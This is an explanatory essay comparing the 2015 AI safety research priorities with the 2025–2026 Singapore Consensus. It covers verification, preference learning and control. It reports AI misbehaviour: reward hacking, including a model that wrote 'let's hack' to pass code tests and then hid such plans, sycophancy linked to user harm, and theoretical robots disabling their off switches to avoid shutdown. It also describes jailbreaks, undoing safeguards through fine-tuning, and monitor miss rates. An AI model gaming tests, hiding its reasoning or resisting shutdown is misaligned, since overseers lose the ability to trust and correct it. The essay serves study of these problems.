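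Governments and non-profits account for most of the growth. Nine of the 21 government contributors came from AI safety institutes in Britain, France, Japan, Korea and Singapore, none of which existed in 2015. The comparison is rough, because a speaker has more chance to influence a meeting than one of 106 contributors has to influence a document, and some people attended the Puerto Rico meeting without being on the programme. The 2026 edition added contributors from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, India's technology ministry and the United Nations Development Programme.

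The works cited show the move towards machine learning more directly. Of the 148 entries in the 2025 reference list, 87 point to arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, compared with 3 of the 85 in 2015. The 2015 research priorities cite two articles from *The Economic Journal* and three from law journals, while the Singapore Consensus cites none from an economics journal or a law review.

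Some economists remained involved. The labour economist David Autor and Anton Korinek, who studies the economics of AI, were informal reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. So was James Manyika, who had spoken on economics in Puerto Rico. The drafters of the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus started from that report, so some economic expertise reached them indirectly.

### Ideas from older kinds of engineering

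*The Singapore Consensus* takes much of its structure from outside machine learning, although machine learning researchers may have dominated its reference list. Its development section moves from specification to design to verification, following what it calls a classic safety engineering framework. It also recommends "system safety" assessment, which aircraft and nuclear engineers have long used to check whether a whole system still works when a component fails, a person makes a mistake or an insider turns hostile.

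Risk analysis contributes methods for assessing accidents that haven't happened yet. One is the event tree, which starts with a failure and follows what could happen next. Suppose an AI agent attempts a harmful action, an automatic monitor misses 10% of such attempts, and a human reviewer misses 20% of what gets past the monitor. The chance that both miss the attempt is 2%. The 20% figure is hard to know for an AI system, because an action disguised well enough to fool the monitor may also be more likely than usual to fool the reviewer. The drafters admit that AI developers don't yet use such techniques widely.

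The 2025 Singapore Consensus has a separate section on metrology, the science of measurement. Metrology is concerned with whether a test gives the same result when repeated and whether it measures the right thing. The Singapore Consensus cites a finding that tests of an AI system's values can give very different results after simple changes to the experiment. One contributor, Agnès Delaborde, came from LNE, France's national metrology laboratory. The 2026 edition has no separate heading for metrology.

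Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, supplied Ashby's law of requisite variety. The agenda states it as the principle that guaranteeing safety generally requires a control system at least as complex as the system it controls. For example, a goalkeeper who can only dive left can't stop shots to the right. For AI, the law suggests that a person can't fully supervise an agent that acts faster and in more ways than the person can respond to. This is less of a problem if the supervisor can stop the agent, since one switch can end many kinds of misbehaviour, but stopping the agent also ends its useful work.

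The Singapore Consensus also borrows from medicine when it proposes field tests that start small and expand, as drug trials do. Most of these borrowings rest on few sources. The only reference for Ashby's law is Ashby's 1956 textbook, and the only one for the history of safety engineering is a 2019 book by Sidney Dekker. The ideas clearly shaped the document, but that doesn't show that specialists in those fields helped write it.

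### The people who took part twice

Five people, out of just under 80 from the first meeting, appear both in the Puerto Rico group photograph and on the Singapore lists of 2025: Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Richard Mallah, Jacob Steinhardt and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. None of the five is an economist or a lawyer.

Of the five, Russell, Tegmark and Mallah had helped to write the 2015 priorities. A few organisations were also involved both times, including the Future of Life Institute, MIRI, and CSER, where Ó hÉigeartaigh works. In 2026 Jaan Tallinn, who had spoken in Puerto Rico, joined the list of contributors.

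The cited literature changed even more than the people. Of the 85 works cited in 2015, only the MIRI paper on corrigibility and a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni are also in the 2025 list. Both agendas quote the same sentence from the 1994 paper, a warning that society will reject autonomous agents unless someone can make them safe.

### The charge of narrowness

Critics had attacked the technical approach to AI safety before the Singapore meeting. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and asked for a "sociotechnical" one. They noted that companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI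 Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that a sociotechnical approach studies an AI system's risks within the wider social and technical systems it belongs to. For example, a program that ranks job applicants might pass every laboratory test and still do harm because employers reject everyone below a certain score.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, traced where the agenda came from by studying online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism (using evidence to do the most good), longtermism (giving great weight to the distant future) and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so its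 ideas spread well beyond it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) links the study to a risk of intellectual monoculture and proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge them.

The records of the two meetings partly support this account. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Toby Ord, whose writings helped to form that community, all attended the Puerto Rico meeting. In Singapore, most of the 26 contributors from non-profits worked for organisations that specialise in AI safety or AI policy, and none represented a trade union, a consumer group or a civil rights organisation. A workshop report from Stanford Ethics in Society describes community advocacy groups as notably absent from much AI safety work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built an intellectual ecosystem outside academia and may have lost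 some of academia's strengths.

But Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community, not to measure its share of the field, so their study can't show how much of either agenda that community wrote. A research problem may also be worth studying even if it came from a small community.

### How broad is the research itself?

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) makes a different objection. It argues that the field's image is narrower than the field itself, and that treating AI safety as mainly about existential risk puts off people who do safety work for other reasons. In November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, and found 2,666. They found 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers, including the 2015 priorities. After screening,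 they read and coded 383 papers.

The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, meaning errors or odd cases in the data. Other large groups covered poor monitoring and badly specified systems. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included the papers on corrigibility and existential risk.

The search method partly explains this result. In statistics, "robust" often means "not easily upset by noisy data", so searching for the word was bound to return many papers on noise. The databases also contain mostly peer-reviewed work, while much research on advanced AI first appears as preprints, company reports or forum posts. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they missed much of this. Their review shows that plenty of safety research is unrelated to extinction, but it doesn't reliably show what share.

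The Singapore agenda does better on this point than its critics might expect. It has headings for robustness, monitoring and specification, and it proposes field tests of AI's effects on jobs, privacy, inequality and mental health. It also cites researchers associated with AI ethics, such as Abeba Birhane on audits and Deborah Raji on benchmarks. But it doesn't name fairness or discrimination as research topics. Russell and colleagues had at least asked in 2015 whether the losses from automation would fall along lines of race, class and gender. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that researchers should judge all efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits, including work on bias and privacy that the field has tended to treat as marginal.

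### The split between safety and ethics

Bias and fairness mostly belong to a separate research community, usually called AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate it is from AI safety research. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They filtered these using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then checked the results with a language model, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 44.6% matched only safety keywords, 45.9% matched only ethics keywords, and 9.5% matched both.

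They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking people who had written together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

The overall figure is higher than the figure for either group because a collaboration between safety and ethics counts against both groups separately but only once in the total. For each of these collaborations, there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so the overall share is 4.9 out of 5.9, or 83%.

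This calculation has no third category for people who work on both subjects, even though Roytburg and Miller classify 51% of these authors as mixed. They must have left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to one side. Either way, the 83% figure probably makes the field look more divided than it is.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the two communities. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the network's shape and would exist without any divide. Path lengths are better evidence of separation, though the gap is modest. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

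The two sides also disagree about priorities. Some ethics researchers argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent from people AI already harms. Some engineers reply that a demand for "justice" is hard to turn into a change to a model. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with experts, reports that the main barrier is access to people and knowledge, and that the interviewees see their goals as compatible. Even so, experts who valued a conference meant for both groups felt it leaned towards safety, because "the safety groups have money and presence".

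People tend to invite those they have worked with, so the Singapore organisers could have produced a lopsided list without intending to exclude anyone. The list did include Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who is well known for work on algorithmic ethics.

### "Necessary but not sufficient"

*The Singapore Consensus* calls technical solutions necessary but not sufficient, and says that safety also depends on how people study and manage risks and put safeguards into practice. This is a fair answer to the part of the criticism that says the list omits tax policy or liability law. Engineers can use a list of technical problems before policy questions such as the minimum wage are settled.

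It is a weaker answer to Lazar and Nelson, who argue that the technical questions contain social ones. For example, in their own section on specification, the drafters ask how an AI system should act when people want different things. They call the disagreement "fundamentally unsolvable" and suggest borrowing from voting and social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences. A computer scientist building such a voting system would still need someone to decide who gets a vote, which is a social question.

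The division of labour also works only if other researchers do the work this agenda leaves out. The 2026 edition acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. Creating those incentives is a problem for economists, lawyers and political scientists, and it falls outside the agenda's scope.

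## Specifying and verifying what an AI system does

The 2015 priorities and both Singapore documents have headings for verification and validation, so readers can trace this family of problems over eleven years. All three justify the work by citing Weld and Etzioni's warning that society will reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". In 2015, mathematical proof was the most credible means of doing so.

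### What a verification theorem promises

A theorem of the kind Russell and colleagues describe covers every situation in which the assumptions φ hold, whereas testing covers only the situations somebody tried. The theorem guarantees nothing when φ is false, and if the requirements ψ are wrong, it guarantees the wrong behavior.

The robot vacuum cleaner that empties its bin onto the carpet has a wrong ψ. Suppose the floor has 100 g of dirt on it, the robot picks up 10 g a minute, emptying the bin takes one minute, and the robot runs for an hour.

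| Plan | Dirt collected | Dirt on the floor at the end | Average dirt on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean once, then stop | 100 g | 0 g | 8.3 g |
| Empty the bin each time the floor is clean | 550 g | 50 g | 52.1 g |
| Empty the bin after five minutes, then each time the floor is clean | 550 g | 0 g | 52.5 g |

If ψ requires the robot to collect as much dirt as possible, both plans that empty the bin satisfy it, since 550 g is the most the robot can collect in an hour. An engineer could give a valid proof that the robot follows one of them. Requiring a clean floor at the end of the hour rules out the second plan but not the third, while requiring a low average rules out both. Even then, the robot could meet this requirement by locking the family out of the house. Somebody has to notice each gap in the specification, and no proof can show that none remain.

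φ and ψ can also go wrong together. Suppose ψ demands at least 300 g per run because φ assumes that the floor starts with at least that much. In a dirty house, the robot would simply clean. In a house with 100 g on the floor, it can meet the requirement only by emptying its bin twice. Russell and colleagues mention this kind of case, where the harm comes from satisfying ψ when φ is false.

The 2015 research priorities included research on verified components, guarantees for systems that learn, proofs about systems that modify themselves, and ways for a machine to learn what people want.

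### Verified parts and self-modifying systems

Russell and colleagues proposed building AI systems on verified components like seL4, an operating-system kernel that engineers had checked mathematically against a formal specification. They also hoped to verify the AI designs themselves by splitting an agent into modules (such as one that predicts and one that chooses actions), proving properties of each, and combining the results. They admitted that nobody had a formal way to define and compare the possible designs.

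Systems that modify themselves raise another problem. Ideally, such a system would prove that its successor is safe before switching to it. If both versions reason with the same formal system, T, the first can rely on its successor's proofs only if it can prove that T never proves anything false. That would imply that T is consistent, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of T's strength can prove its own consistency. The first version could rely on the proofs of a successor that reasons with a weaker system, but that successor would then need a still weaker system for its own successor. In 2015 it was unclear whether this limitation could be avoided.

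Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe a partial answer, a model of a reasoner called a logical inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. It can come to trust its own reasoning without proving that the reasoning is sound, which avoids Gödel's obstacle. The theory left open how much computation a given task would need, which makes it hard to apply to a real system.

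Neither Singapore document has a heading for proofs about self-modifying systems, but a version of the difficulty now arises in practice. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and that nobody has verified the systems that do the overseeing.

### Proofs about neural networks

A system that learns is harder to verify than ordinary software because its behaviour depends on its training data. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε". In the simplest case, the examples are independent and one of the |H| possible versions of the system makes no mistakes. It is then enough to have

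*m* ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

training examples. A small network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 32 million possible versions. If ε and δ are both 1%, the formula asks for about 2.2 billion examples. Networks often do well with far fewer, but then this guarantee doesn't apply. Russell and colleagues called such sample sizes prohibitive.

Researchers have made more progress by checking a network after training. They have held a yearly competition since 2020, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each task consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. For an image classifier, the input condition might be that no pixel changes by more than a certain amount, and the output condition that the label stays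 the same. The verifier has to prove that every input meeting the first condition produces an output meeting the second, or find an input that doesn't.

The leading verifiers combine bounding with splitting. For example, a tiny network might compute *y* = *x* − max(0, *x* − 0.5) for *x* between 0 and 1, where ψ is the property that *y* never exceeds 0.6. A quick bound subtracts the smallest value of the second term, 0, from the largest value of *x*, 1. This shows only that *y* is at most 1, which isn't enough to prove ψ. The verifier therefore splits the problem at *x* = 0.5, where the second term switches on. Below 0.5, *y* equals *x*, so it is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, *y* is always 0.5, so ψ holds for every input. One switch gives two cases, but 20 switches can give more than a million, and real networks have many thousands of switches. Verifiers need good bounds to settle most of the cases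 without splitting them.

The winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks on the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. But the networks are much smaller than large language models, which have billions of parameters. The largest has 138 million parameters and is used in only 18 tasks. One benchmark uses transformers, the design behind language models, but its proposers cut them down to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters.

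Even small networks can be too hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues include six image classifiers that a researcher had trained to give provable results. With 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks, the verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of them, and on 14% for the worst network. Training a network to be provable also makes it less accurate. One of the six classifiers labels 84% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 66% that the label was correct and would stay the same under tiny changes to the pixels.

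The assumptions can be very narrow too. In a benchmark for indoor robots, φ allows the camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark checks a small classifier that should recognise when someone asks a chatbot if it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers a box of these numbers that contains various rephrasings of the question. The proof doesn't show that a real user's phrasing will fall inside the box, and it covers only the classifier, not the language model.

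The requirement ψ was itself hard to state. Until 2026 the competition's standard language couldn't describe two runs of the same network, which are needed to state that a larger input gives a larger output. Researchers working on power grids had to build part of their requirement into the network because the language had no sines or cosines. The verifiers also make mistakes, and NeuralSAT, one of the better ones, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers want every claim of safety to eventually come with a proof that another program can check.

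Some researchers are trying another approach to language models, as in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), which is to translate them into automata, simple machines that move between states by fixed rules. Theorists know a lot about what automata can and can't do, and a faithful translation would let them apply that knowledge to transformers. If an automaton only roughly imitated a model, a proof about the automaton would establish much less about the model.

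### Learning what people want

The remaining request concerned ψ itself. Russell and colleagues doubted that anyone could write down human preferences for a system that acts in many areas of life. Even the law, taken literally, wouldn't be enough, because laws depend on people interpreting them sensibly. One alternative was inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had helped to develop. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward, a score for good outcomes, and the system learns how to behave. In the inverse version, the system observes a person's behavior and infers the reward that person seems to be pursuing.

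People's behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they want, so an observer needs a theory of human mistakes before it can infer their goals. Critch and Krueger give the example of a law student who fails an exam. The likely cause is lack of ability if the student has a poor memory and reads slowly, but it may be lack of interest if the student is brilliant. The observer also has to account for people's beliefs. A doctor who prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient probably doesn't know about the allergy, but a system that ignored this possibility would conclude that the doctor wants to harm the patient.

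In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a set-up, now usually called an assistance game, in which a machine works with a person instead of only observing them. Both try to achieve the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. Because the machine is uncertain about the goal, it has a reason to ask. Suppose a cleaning robot finds some papers on the floor and judges that there is a 70% chance they are rubbish. Throwing away rubbish earns 1 point, throwing away papers the owner wants loses 10, and asking loses 0.1.

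- Throwing them away has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3.
- Leaving them alone is worth 0.
- Asking first, and throwing them away only if the owner agrees, is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.6.

The robot asks. A robot that was certain of its goal would see no benefit in asking.

Critch and Krueger describe 2019 experiments by Milli and Dragan that compared robots that assumed people were trying to teach them with robots that took people's actions literally. The literal robots were more reliable, even when people were trying to teach. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add the more fundamental objection that assistance games assume there is a goal to discover, but people's preferences can be incomplete and can change under the machine's influence. For example, a music app could make its users easier to please by narrowing their taste.

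Chatbot developers mostly chose a simpler method, learning from human feedback. The model writes two answers, A and B, and a person picks the better one. After many such choices, a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* so that

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

An answer that scores 2 points higher should win about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. People only have to recognise a good answer, not define one or even be able to write one.

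The 2015 text does not describe learning from human feedback in this form. The closest passage is half a sentence suggesting that researchers try other assumptions about the person whose preferences they are learning, with a reference to a paper on preference learning by Chu and Ghahramani. Inverse reinforcement learning gets an explanation and two references. The text correctly identifies the problem, that engineers would have to learn preferences instead of writing them down, but it presents watching people act as the main way for machines to learn them.

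### Reward hacking and conflicting preferences

When developers train a chatbot on a reward model, the model's score takes the place of ψ, and the chatbot can make the same mistake as the vacuum cleaner. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Russell and colleagues predicted in 2015 that very capable systems would try to manipulate their reward signals, but much simpler systems turned out to be capable of reward hacking. Critch and Krueger describe a 2016 system that learned to drive in circles collecting points in a boat-racing game and never finished the race.

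By 2025 language models were gaming tests of their computer code. *The Singapore Consensus* describes a model that wrote "let's hack" and then passed its programming tests without solving the underlying problems. When the developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them. This is a serious problem for validation, because reading a model's written reasoning is one way to find out that its ψ is wrong.

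User feedback creates a subtler version of this problem, because a chatbot that learns to say what people approve of may learn to agree with them. In 2025, the Singapore Consensus treated this as a technical example of a badly chosen goal. A year later, Bengio and colleagues linked such behaviour to psychosis, mental health crises and suicide among users. They also report that OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025 failed to catch excessive flattery in GPT-4o.

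Both Singapore documents call for better ways to find loopholes in a specification before training starts. They also address whose preferences count, a question the 2015 paper mostly passed over when it referred to "our" values. Even the voting procedures they recommend don't always produce an answer. For example, if three equally large groups rank three possible chatbot responses to a medical question, majorities can prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

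| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Full answer | Answer with a warning | Refusal |
| Doctors | Answer with a warning | Refusal | Full answer |
| Lawyers | Refusal | Full answer | Answer with a warning |

Two of three groups prefer a full answer to an answer with a warning, two prefer an answer with a warning to a refusal, and two prefer a refusal to a full answer. Whatever the developer chooses, a majority prefers another option. A single person's preferences can be inconsistent in a similar way, and *The Singapore Consensus* notes that existing methods wrongly assume that each person's preferences are stable.

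Companies now make many of these choices themselves and publish them. Bengio and colleagues call it an emerging best practice for developers to issue a "specification" or "constitution" that describes how a model should behave. These documents are largely in ordinary prose, which a language model can interpret much as a person would. That partly removes the old difficulty of turning the law into a formula, but it also makes it harder to prove that a model complies, because a word like "honest" has no formal definition.

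### Robustness and guaranteed safety by design

A robust system behaves as intended even on unfamiliar inputs and under deliberate attack. For the competition's image classifiers, φ can describe the permitted attacks exactly. For a chatbot, φ would have to cover anything a person might type, and ψ would have to define a harmful answer. Developers therefore rely on adversarial training, in which they search for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to resist them. Bengio and colleagues cite a contest in which participants made over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercially deployed systems, though they add that developers have made attacks take much more effort. Open-weight models are even harder to protect because an attacker can change the model itself. In 2025, a few dozen steps of further training were often enough to undo the safeguards.

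*The Singapore Consensus* also includes a more ambitious programme called guaranteed safety by design. Researchers would build the system so that it meets its specification with certainty, or with a probability they can calculate, instead of checking a finished network.

- Program synthesis extracts part of what a network has learned and rewrites it as ordinary code, which a verifier can check.
- Verifiable world models describe mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Such a model would supply φ.
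- Compositional verification builds large systems from small verified parts, starting with the hardware. This is the 2015 request for verified components in a new form.

The paper illustrates program synthesis with a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that captures how they recognise their mother. It presents this limit partly as a benefit, since a system that can do less is easier to keep safe. The limit is also the main weakness of the approach, because people use machine learning most for tasks they can't program themselves, and verified code is hardest to obtain for those tasks.

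According to both Singapore documents, current models and methods don't allow these techniques to give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Guaranteed safety by design had its own subsection in 2025 but shares a paragraph with other quantitative methods in the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues describe these methods as neither common nor practical for frontier AI, but they think the work could become useful.

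### Cheaper proofs

Formal proof used to require a great deal of skilled labour. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), an essay by one of the developers of GPUVerify, gives an example. GPUVerify checks programs for graphics processors, where thousands of threads run at once and can interfere with each other's data. To verify a program with loops, it needs invariants, which are statements that remain true on every pass through the loop. These were often too intricate to expect ordinary programmers to write, so the tool generated candidates and discarded the ones it couldn't prove. When the candidates weren't good enough, users got a warning that looked just like one for a real bug.

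AI has made this kind of work much easier. According to the essay, the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof, and AI agents now write large computer-checked proofs. A separate program, the proof checker, checks every step, so nobody has to trust the agent. Agents can also build verification tools. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to create a neural network verifier in two months. Ladner and colleagues report that it came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 tasks, while the winner settled 3,164.

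A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem is the right one to prove. *Grading the Graders* (2026) makes this point about Lean, a widely used proof checker. Lean checks the proofs, but the language model still chooses and writes the statements to be proved. Suppose an agent has to prove that a sorting program works, and it states the requirement as "each number in the output is at least as large as the one before". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because the agent left out the condition that the output contain the same numbers as the input. A manager who sees only that the proof passed won't notice the omission.

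Finding the right requirement can take a lot of checking by experts. The official rules of SPIR-V, a language for graphics processors, had long confused users. The GPUVerify developer's group at Imperial College London wrote a formal model of the rules and compared it with the official text, several test suites, a checking tool and the judgement of engineers at Google. Every disagreement exposed an error in the model or in what it was compared with. AI agents could speed up many of these comparisons, but someone who knows what the rules are for still has to decide which side is wrong.

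Proofs that take little effort to produce still depend on their assumptions, φ, being true. GPUVerify's guarantees assumed that the compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, worked correctly. When the GPUVerify developer's group tested such compilers with random programs, they found more than 50 bugs.

Researchers are now applying formal proof to AI agents, mostly by verifying the software around the language model rather than the model itself. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) deals with skills, add-ons that give an agent new abilities. It treats the model as an adversary that might output anything, and aims to prove that a skill stays within its permitted capabilities even then. The specification φ therefore includes almost nothing about the model, so the proof doesn't depend on the model behaving well. Proof still takes so much work that the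 paper recommends it mainly for the few skills that could do serious damage, such as those that make payments, and leaves the rest to testing. The guarantee is useful but limited, since a skill with permission to make payments can still pay the wrong person.

Other researchers check an agent's actions against formal rules while it works. A rule might require that a person approve a payment before the agent sends any money. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that some monitors can now check each rule in milliseconds. Translating what people want from ordinary language into formal rules and applying the methods to larger systems remain open problems.

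### What became of the 2015 requests

Researchers worked on all four requests, whether or not the 2015 paper was the reason.

| Request in 2015 | Form it took | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified components | Proofs about the software around a model | Promising for agents with narrow permissions |
| Guarantees for learning systems | Proofs about individual trained networks | Works for small networks and narrow assumptions |
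| Proofs about self-modifying systems | Theories of reasoning that replace proof with probability | No practical method |
| Learning human preferences | Learning from human feedback | Widely used, but open to reward hacking |

Research on learning human preferences had the most practical success, through a method the 2015 document barely mentioned. Neural network verification followed the 2015 agenda most closely. It still uses the 2015 form of theorem almost unchanged, but it can't yet handle the systems people worry about most. Easier proofs will probably help most with verified components, because engineers can often say exactly what a piece of software should never do. They will help much less with a chatbot whose specification ψ is a long document in English.

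Weld and Etzioni's warning has so far been only partly right. Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI agents has risen sharply since 2025, even though nobody can prove that the models behind them are safe. They also report that doubts about reliability and security are holding back adoption.

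## Keeping control of a running system

Control is about correcting mistakes that people discover once a system is running, whereas specification and verification are mostly done beforehand. Russell and colleagues ask, "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" In the short-term half of their paper, fixing it means handing control of a vehicle or weapon back to a person, and in the long-term half it means keeping authority over a very capable system that has reasons to avoid shutdown.

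### Handing control back to a person

Russell and colleagues wanted research on how self-driving cars should hand control to their drivers. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h is approaching roadworks that it can't interpret. It covers 28 metres a second, so a driver who needs five seconds to look up and take the wheel needs a warning about 140 metres ahead. Russell and colleagues also saw cars as a test-bed for the wider question of how people and computers should divide their work so that people use their judgement on the decisions where it matters most. For weapons, the question also involves the laws of war.

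The Singapore Consensus left cars out, but the wider question arose again with AI agents, which can act far faster than a person can check. In the companion report to the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues recommend asking for human approval only at chosen points. They cite guidance from Singapore's IMDA that lists four such points: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that the user has set. Even then, people who see many confirmation requests start approving them without reading, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic found that experienced users let its agents proceed automatically more often, but also interrupt them more often.

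### Why a machine might avoid shutdown

In the long term, a system might resist being switched off even if it has no survival instinct. Russell and colleagues assume only that it picks the actions that best allow it to complete its task. Suppose a robot that fetches coffee succeeds 95% of the time if nobody interferes. If there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, its chance of success drops to 85.5%. Disabling the switch restores the 95% chance, so a robot built only to maximise its chance of success will disable the switch if it can. The same reasoning applies if somebody wants to give the robot a different job or change how it makes decisions, because it wouldn't deliver the coffee then either. The robot also has a reason to gather resources that help with almost any task, such as information.

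In response, Russell and colleagues asked for ways to design a system's goals or decision procedure to make the system corrigible. They also suggested studying goals of limited scope, systems that give little weight to the distant future, and simple systems that already show these subgoals. They proposed "containers" as a fallback in case none of this worked.

### Corrigibility and indifference

Nate Soares and three colleagues had already written a paper on corrigibility, which the 2015 priorities cite. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out their four conditions. A corrigible system:

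- tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- doesn't manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a broken shutdown button;
- preserves their ability to correct it as it develops.

Soares and colleagues looked for a way to make an existing system accept shutdown without changing what it did the rest of the time. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues explain in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that the best this approach could achieve was indifference to being shut down. Suppose that finishing a job is worth 2 points to a robot, and its designer adds a bonus for being off. If the bonus is 1, the robot gains by disabling its switch. If the bonus is 3, it gains by switching itself off. If the bonus is exactly 2, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to repair a broken switch, which the third condition requires it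 to do.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues applied the assistance game to the off switch. The robot again aims to benefit a person, but it doesn't know how much a particular action would benefit her. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

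- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Deferring to a person who always decides correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfect human this gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If *U* is the action's value to the person, the gain is

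Δ = min( E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) ).

In the example, deferring beats switching off by 6 (the first term) and beats acting at once by 4 (the second term).

People make mistakes, though. If the person errs with probability *e*, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*,

which beats acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. The limit gets stricter as the robot becomes more confident.

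| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Deferring wins if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |

In this example, the robot defers only to someone who is wrong less often than the robot would be. That is sometimes right, as with a self-driving car that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the same rule also means that an overconfident system will be hard to correct. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be less useful, especially when it has many options.

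For deferring to benefit the robot, the person's decision must also depend on whether the action is good. If she tosses a coin, deferring is worth only 1, so the robot does better by bypassing her. If she approves everything out of fatigue, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting without oversight.

Later papers relaxed some of the original model's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) deals with players who have incomplete information. The original model assumes a single decision and a person who acts at least roughly in line with consistent preferences. It also assumes that her use of the switch is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. Most importantly,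 the model assumes that the robot already aims to benefit her, which nobody knows how to guarantee in a real system.

### How far the theory supports the worry

Later theorists tried to show when a system would resist shutdown. Thorstad, a sceptic, argues that their theorems don't show that a system about to cause an existential catastrophe would be hard to switch off.

In 2024 Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, a system that expects a better outcome from staying on will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. A system that expects a better outcome from shutdown will press the button itself. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which wants to eat something it found on a walk but drops it when he asks. A request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong, and a system that values people's wishes also has a reason to obey. This resembles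 the reasoning behind the off-switch game and has the same gap, since it works only for a system that already gives weight to what people want.

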